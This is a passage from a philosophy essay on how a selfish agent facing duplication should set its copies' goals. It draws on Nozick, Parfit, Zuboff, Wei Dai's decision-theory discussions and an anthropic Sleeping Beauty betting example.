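Jacob Ross argues that we can't make sense of such cases without giving up basic intuitions of everyday ethics, and that it doesn't help to deny that the original ceases to exist. Noonan, replying to Ross, rejects both claims. But on the multiple occupancy view, the rewrite looks more like an ethical question, because it moves pleasure from one existing person to another.

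#### Only one successor, or none

Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a later person is the original if she continues the original closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. If the successor in the old body is the closest continuer, a selfish original cares only about that successor. If the two successors tie, neither is the original, so an agent that cares only about the person it will be values neither.

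The original's preferences can then depend on tiny differences between the copies. Suppose the copies would otherwise be tied. If a technician erased the other copy's memory of breakfast, the chooser would become the closest continuer and take its 1 unit, so the original would pay up to 1 unit for the erasure. It would pay even more to have the technician erase the chooser's memory of breakfast instead and make the chooser give, because the other copy would then be the closest continuer and get 2 units. An original that finds this absurd could let its concern for each copy vary with closeness, so that two nearly perfect copies would get nearly equal shares of its concern.

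The forum essay *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self* argues that the original consciousness ends when the brain containing it is destroyed, even if a copy exists. An original that agrees cares only about the successor in its old body, so it wants that successor to take and the duplicate to give.

This original needs to change only the duplicate's goals. Wei Dai suggested something similar in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), an essay on what people should expect to experience if they can split and merge. A commenter had said that giving up his thread of subjective experience would be almost the same as death. Wei Dai suggested that someone who feels this way could leave himself as he is, create a copy that switches to updateless decision theory before it starts running, and give the copy most of his resources.

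If a coin toss decides which copy chooses, and only the duplicate has a goal that leads it to give, the successor in the old body can expect 1.5 units, the most it could get. An original that cares equally about both copies gets an average of 0.75 units, halfway between the results of changing neither copy's goal and changing both.

Finally, some people think that duplication ends the person, because one person can't be identical to two and neither of the two has a better claim to be the original. A selfish original that believes this should try to avoid being copied, just as it would try to avoid death. If it can't, it has no reason to care what the copies do.

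| The original's view | Goal it passes on | Does the problem arise? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological connections matter (Parfit) | Equal concern for both copies | Yes, especially as the copies grow apart |
| Two people shared one body (Lewis) | Equal concern for both copies | Yes, between people who existed all along |
| The closest continuer is the original (Nozick) | The good of the closest continuer | Yes, if the other copy can affect that successor; not in a tie |
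| Survival requires the same body | The good of the successor in the old body | Yes, if the duplicate can affect that successor |
| Duplication ends the person | None | No |

Someone made a related suggestion in 2023, in reply to Wei Dai's list of open problems. A copy that doesn't know whether it is the original would follow the original's interests. If the original no longer exists, the copy would follow the interests of the successor the original would have named. This makes the copies agree, because "the original" refers to the same agent for both. But the original still has to know whom it would name.

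### An original that is unsure

An original may find more than one of these views plausible. Suppose it gives a probability of *b* to the view that survival requires the same body, and otherwise thinks both copies matter equally. If a unit of pleasure counts the same on either view, the successor in the old body gets a share of

½(1 − *b*) + *b* = ½ + *b*/2

If the successor in the old body is the chooser, the original wants it to give only if *b* is below 1/3. At *b* = 0.4, the share is 0.7, so the original wants this successor to take and the duplicate to give. The possibility that duplication ends the person doesn't affect this ranking, because neither copy would then count. It only reduces the rewrite's value, by half if the original thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it won't survive in either copy.

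The original could instead give its copies the goal "the good of whoever continues me, according to the correct theory". Both copies would then want the same thing and could use any good arguments they learned later. This works only if there is a correct theory. In Parfit's Combined Spectrum, a series of imagined cases, more and more of someone's body and mind is replaced with a different person's. Moore and Gottlieb describe the series as showing that "will that person be me?" can be an empty question. If the question is empty, the original can't leave its copies to discover the answer and has to choose the shares itself.

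The agent also has to decide how its new goal should treat changes in the number of copies. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Wei Dai asks whether someone who will be tortured in an hour should make as many copies of himself as he can who won't be tortured, so that he can expect to be one of them. Suppose the torture is worth −100 and he makes nine copies whose hour is worth 0. The average rises from −100 to −10, but the total stays at −100. Someone who passes on the goal of a high average therefore gives his successors a reason to make copies whenever something bad is about to happen to one of them.

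Wei Dai argued that many human preferences are about what we expect to experience, and that there is no obvious way to translate them into a utility function for updateless choice. He suggested choosing the translation that would be most successful in evolution, but recognized that which translation that is depends on the part of reality one looks at. Twelve years later, he wrote that he wasn't aware of any significant progress and had mostly stopped working on the problem.

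### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

*Where do selfish values come from?* gives three designs for a selfish agent, one of which has a fixed description of the favoured individual in its utility function. That description would depend on the theory of survival used to write it. Both copies fit a description that lists memories and character, but only one fits a description that follows one body through time. In either case, the copies agree about whose good they want.

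Wei Dai doesn't think humans start out with this design, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. He thinks we may have one of the other two designs, in which either an agent's utility depends on its own perceptions or its concern narrows with each observation. Or, he thinks, we may have started with one of those and later changed ourselves into agents with a fixed description.

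An agent can make this change by *freezing* its values, permanently adopting whatever it values at that moment, or by *rewinding* them to what they were before some observation changed them. If an agent's concern narrows, the result depends on which moment it chooses.

| Values it adopts permanently | Who counts | 1 for itself or 2 for the other copy | 1 for itself or 2 for a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
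| From before its first observation | Everyone | Gives | Gives |
| From just before the copying | Anyone who has observed exactly what the original has | Gives | Takes |
| From after the copying, while the copies have still observed the same things | Anyone who has observed exactly what both copies have | Gives | Takes |
| From after it learns it is the chooser | Itself, and anyone else with the same observations | Takes | Takes |

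Freezing the goal just before the copying therefore produces something close to a goal that covers the whole lineage. It may also cover someone unrelated to the original, because in a large enough universe such a person might have made exactly the same observations. If the copies wait to freeze their goals until they know their roles, their rivalry becomes permanent, because each then has a fixed goal that excludes the other.

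An agent whose utility depends on its own perceptions has to act earlier, before it is copied. After copying, each copy values only its own stream of perceptions, even if both perceive exactly the same things. If the copies freeze their values at that point, they lock in two conflicting goals.

Wei Dai thinks an AI would freeze its current values, but people might rewind theirs because they judge by something he finds mysterious and calls "normativity" or "philosophy". They might instead keep their "irrational" way of deciding because they value a way of deciding that isn't too alien. If the original cares equally about both copies, keeping it loses 1/2 unit per successor in the gift choice, so this makes sense only if being less alien is worth more than that.

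An agent that rewinds may have trouble limiting its concern to its lineage. Suppose the chooser decides that learning its role shouldn't have ended its concern for the other copy, because observations shouldn't change what an agent values. The same reason applies to every earlier observation, so the chooser ends up caring about everyone. An original that freezes its values before the copying avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to think that any of its values are mistaken.

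Rewinding leads to an impersonal goal only if the agent originally cared about everyone. Wei Dai assumes this for the design whose concern narrows, but humans may have developed differently. One commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* says that infants first have to form the concept of a person, and then learn concern for themselves and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly other people's feelings affect them. On this account, someone who rewound her values to infancy would have no concept of other people, let alone equal concern for them.

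Another commenter suggests that an agent whose concern narrows might not want to freeze its values. It could treat "selfishness" as a goal it doesn't fully know yet, and its observations as evidence about whom that goal covers. Freezing would then lock in its current best guess. He thinks such an agent is much the same as one with a fixed description.

An agent with one future can leave its later self to find out what its goal is, because it can expect that self to know the goal better. But after copying, the copy that makes the choice and the copy that doesn't will each conclude that the goal was about itself, and they can't both be right about what the original wanted. An original that cares about both copies should therefore not leave the question to them.

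### From the lineage to everyone

The instrumental argument for rewriting the goals supports concern only for successors the original already values. A respondent to Wei Dai's 2023 list goes further, claiming that committing to care about one's copies is always sensible, so failing to do so is irrational. The respondent adds that rational copies should be able to resolve their disagreement by negotiating. Each copy has something to offer before the copies know their roles, but once they know, the chooser has nothing to gain from negotiating, so the original still needs to act first. Even if the respondent is right about caring for copies, the claim doesn't apply to strangers.

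Trade can also give the original's copies a reason to be generous to some strangers. Suppose the copies will have chances to give strangers 2 units instead of taking 1 for themselves, and strangers will have equally many chances to do the same for the copies. If the copies' willingness to give raises the probability that each stranger gives by *r*, the copies lose 1 unit and gain an expected 2*r* units from each pair of choices, so they should give if *r* is above 1/2. But this only gives them a reason to be generous to strangers who respond to generosity. An impersonal goal would also count infants, animals and the other copy in the one-sided gift choice, none of whom can return the favour.

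#### Could a selfish agent be wrong about who it is?

One way to get from self-concern to concern for everyone is to argue that everyone is the same person. Zuboff (1990) imagines exchanging parts of your brain and body with a duplicate, one small bit at a time. You don't seem to switch places with the duplicate at any stage, but once all the bits have been exchanged, you seem to have switched. He concludes that one person was in both places all along, and that there is only one person in all conscious life, whose experiences falsely appear to belong to many.

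If Zuboff is right, a selfish chooser gives as soon as it understands the argument, whether the other party is its copy or a stranger. It already had the right goal and was only mistaken about who would enjoy the 2 units. If it thinks Zuboff is right with probability *z*, it should give a stranger 2 units instead of taking 1 when *z* is above 1/2, and give 1,000 units instead of taking 1 when *z* is above 1/1,000. If the gift is large enough, even a selfish agent that thinks the view is very unlikely should act like an altruist.

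*The Anthropic Trilemma* considers an apparently opposite view, that no thread connects anyone's experiences over time. On this view, Yudkowsky has no more reason to expect to wake up as himself than as Britney Spears. People might avoid cheating their neighbours because they would expect to have their neighbours' experiences as much as their own. But the view also allows someone not to care about any future person, including the one who wakes up in her bed. Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept the view. He says that if he were really selfish, he doesn't think he could jump off a cliff and feel smug that a different person would hit the ground.

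A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* wonders whether people really have selfish values, or just assume without noticing that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If they are only making that assumption, correcting it would be enough to make them care about others. This seems unlikely to explain the gift choice. The two copies shared a mind until recently, so the chooser knows that the other copy's pleasure is as real as its own, but it still takes the gift.

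#### A thicker veil of ignorance

Armstrong mentions that one would like to argue from a veil of ignorance and updateless precommitments to general altruism, but he leaves the argument for another time. It could start from the original, which prefers that the chooser give because it doesn't know which copy it will wake up as. Someone who didn't know which of two strangers she was would do the same calculation, since the copies' shared past plays no part in it. If the original thinks it should ignore which copy it will turn out to be, it's unclear why it should pay attention to which person it already is.

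Another comment in the 2023 discussion imagines an agent behind a veil of ignorance that hides even more. The agent has just woken up, knows nothing about the world, and has its goals written down in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it can commit itself to cooperate with every agent that has ever been in this position or ever will be. An agent that made this commitment wouldn't later kill another one in its sleep to steal five dollars. The commenter thinks cooperating this widely would probably raise the total, and so each agent's expected share.

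The main objection is that nobody has been in this position, whereas an original does exist before its copies. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), an essay on combining evidential decision theory with beliefs that change on waking, argues that losses calculated from an earlier point of view don't matter to an agent who never had that point of view.

The essay's example is a version of Sleeping Beauty. In round numbers, the experimenters offer Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, they offer another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she gives tails a probability of 2/3 on waking and treats her awakenings as linked, she finds every bet attractive when they offer it, but taking them all loses her $2 however the coin lands.

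According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Beauty should commit on Sunday, if she can, to taking only the first bet. If she hasn't, she has no reason on waking to refuse a bet she now expects to win. The essay compares this to the counterfactual mugging, where an agent that can commit beforehand should agree to pay, but one that is "born into" the problem needn't.

An original about to be copied is like Beauty on Sunday, since it can still act for both copies. But it never had an earlier chance to act for everyone, before it was anyone in particular. The essay admits that it can't refute someone who simply believes in acting on the policy that was best beforehand. People who already hold that principle may therefore find the veil persuasive, but it doesn't give a selfish agent a new reason to adopt the principle.

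It is also hard to decide what the veil should hide. If it hides only which human one is, it supports concern for all humans. If it also hides one's species, animals count too. If it hides one's goals, as the sealed envelope does, an agent has to weigh pleasure against paperclips before it can compare totals. The original doesn't face this difficulty with its copies, because it only has to consider the successors it will actually have and what it doesn't yet know about them.

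A defender of the veil can reply that it is fair to ignore who one happens to be, even if nobody was ever able to agree to do so. This is probably the best reason for extending the goal to everyone, but a purely selfish original doesn't value fairness. The reason also has little to do with copying, because if fairness gives the original a reason to care about strangers, it gives the same reason to people who will never have a copy.
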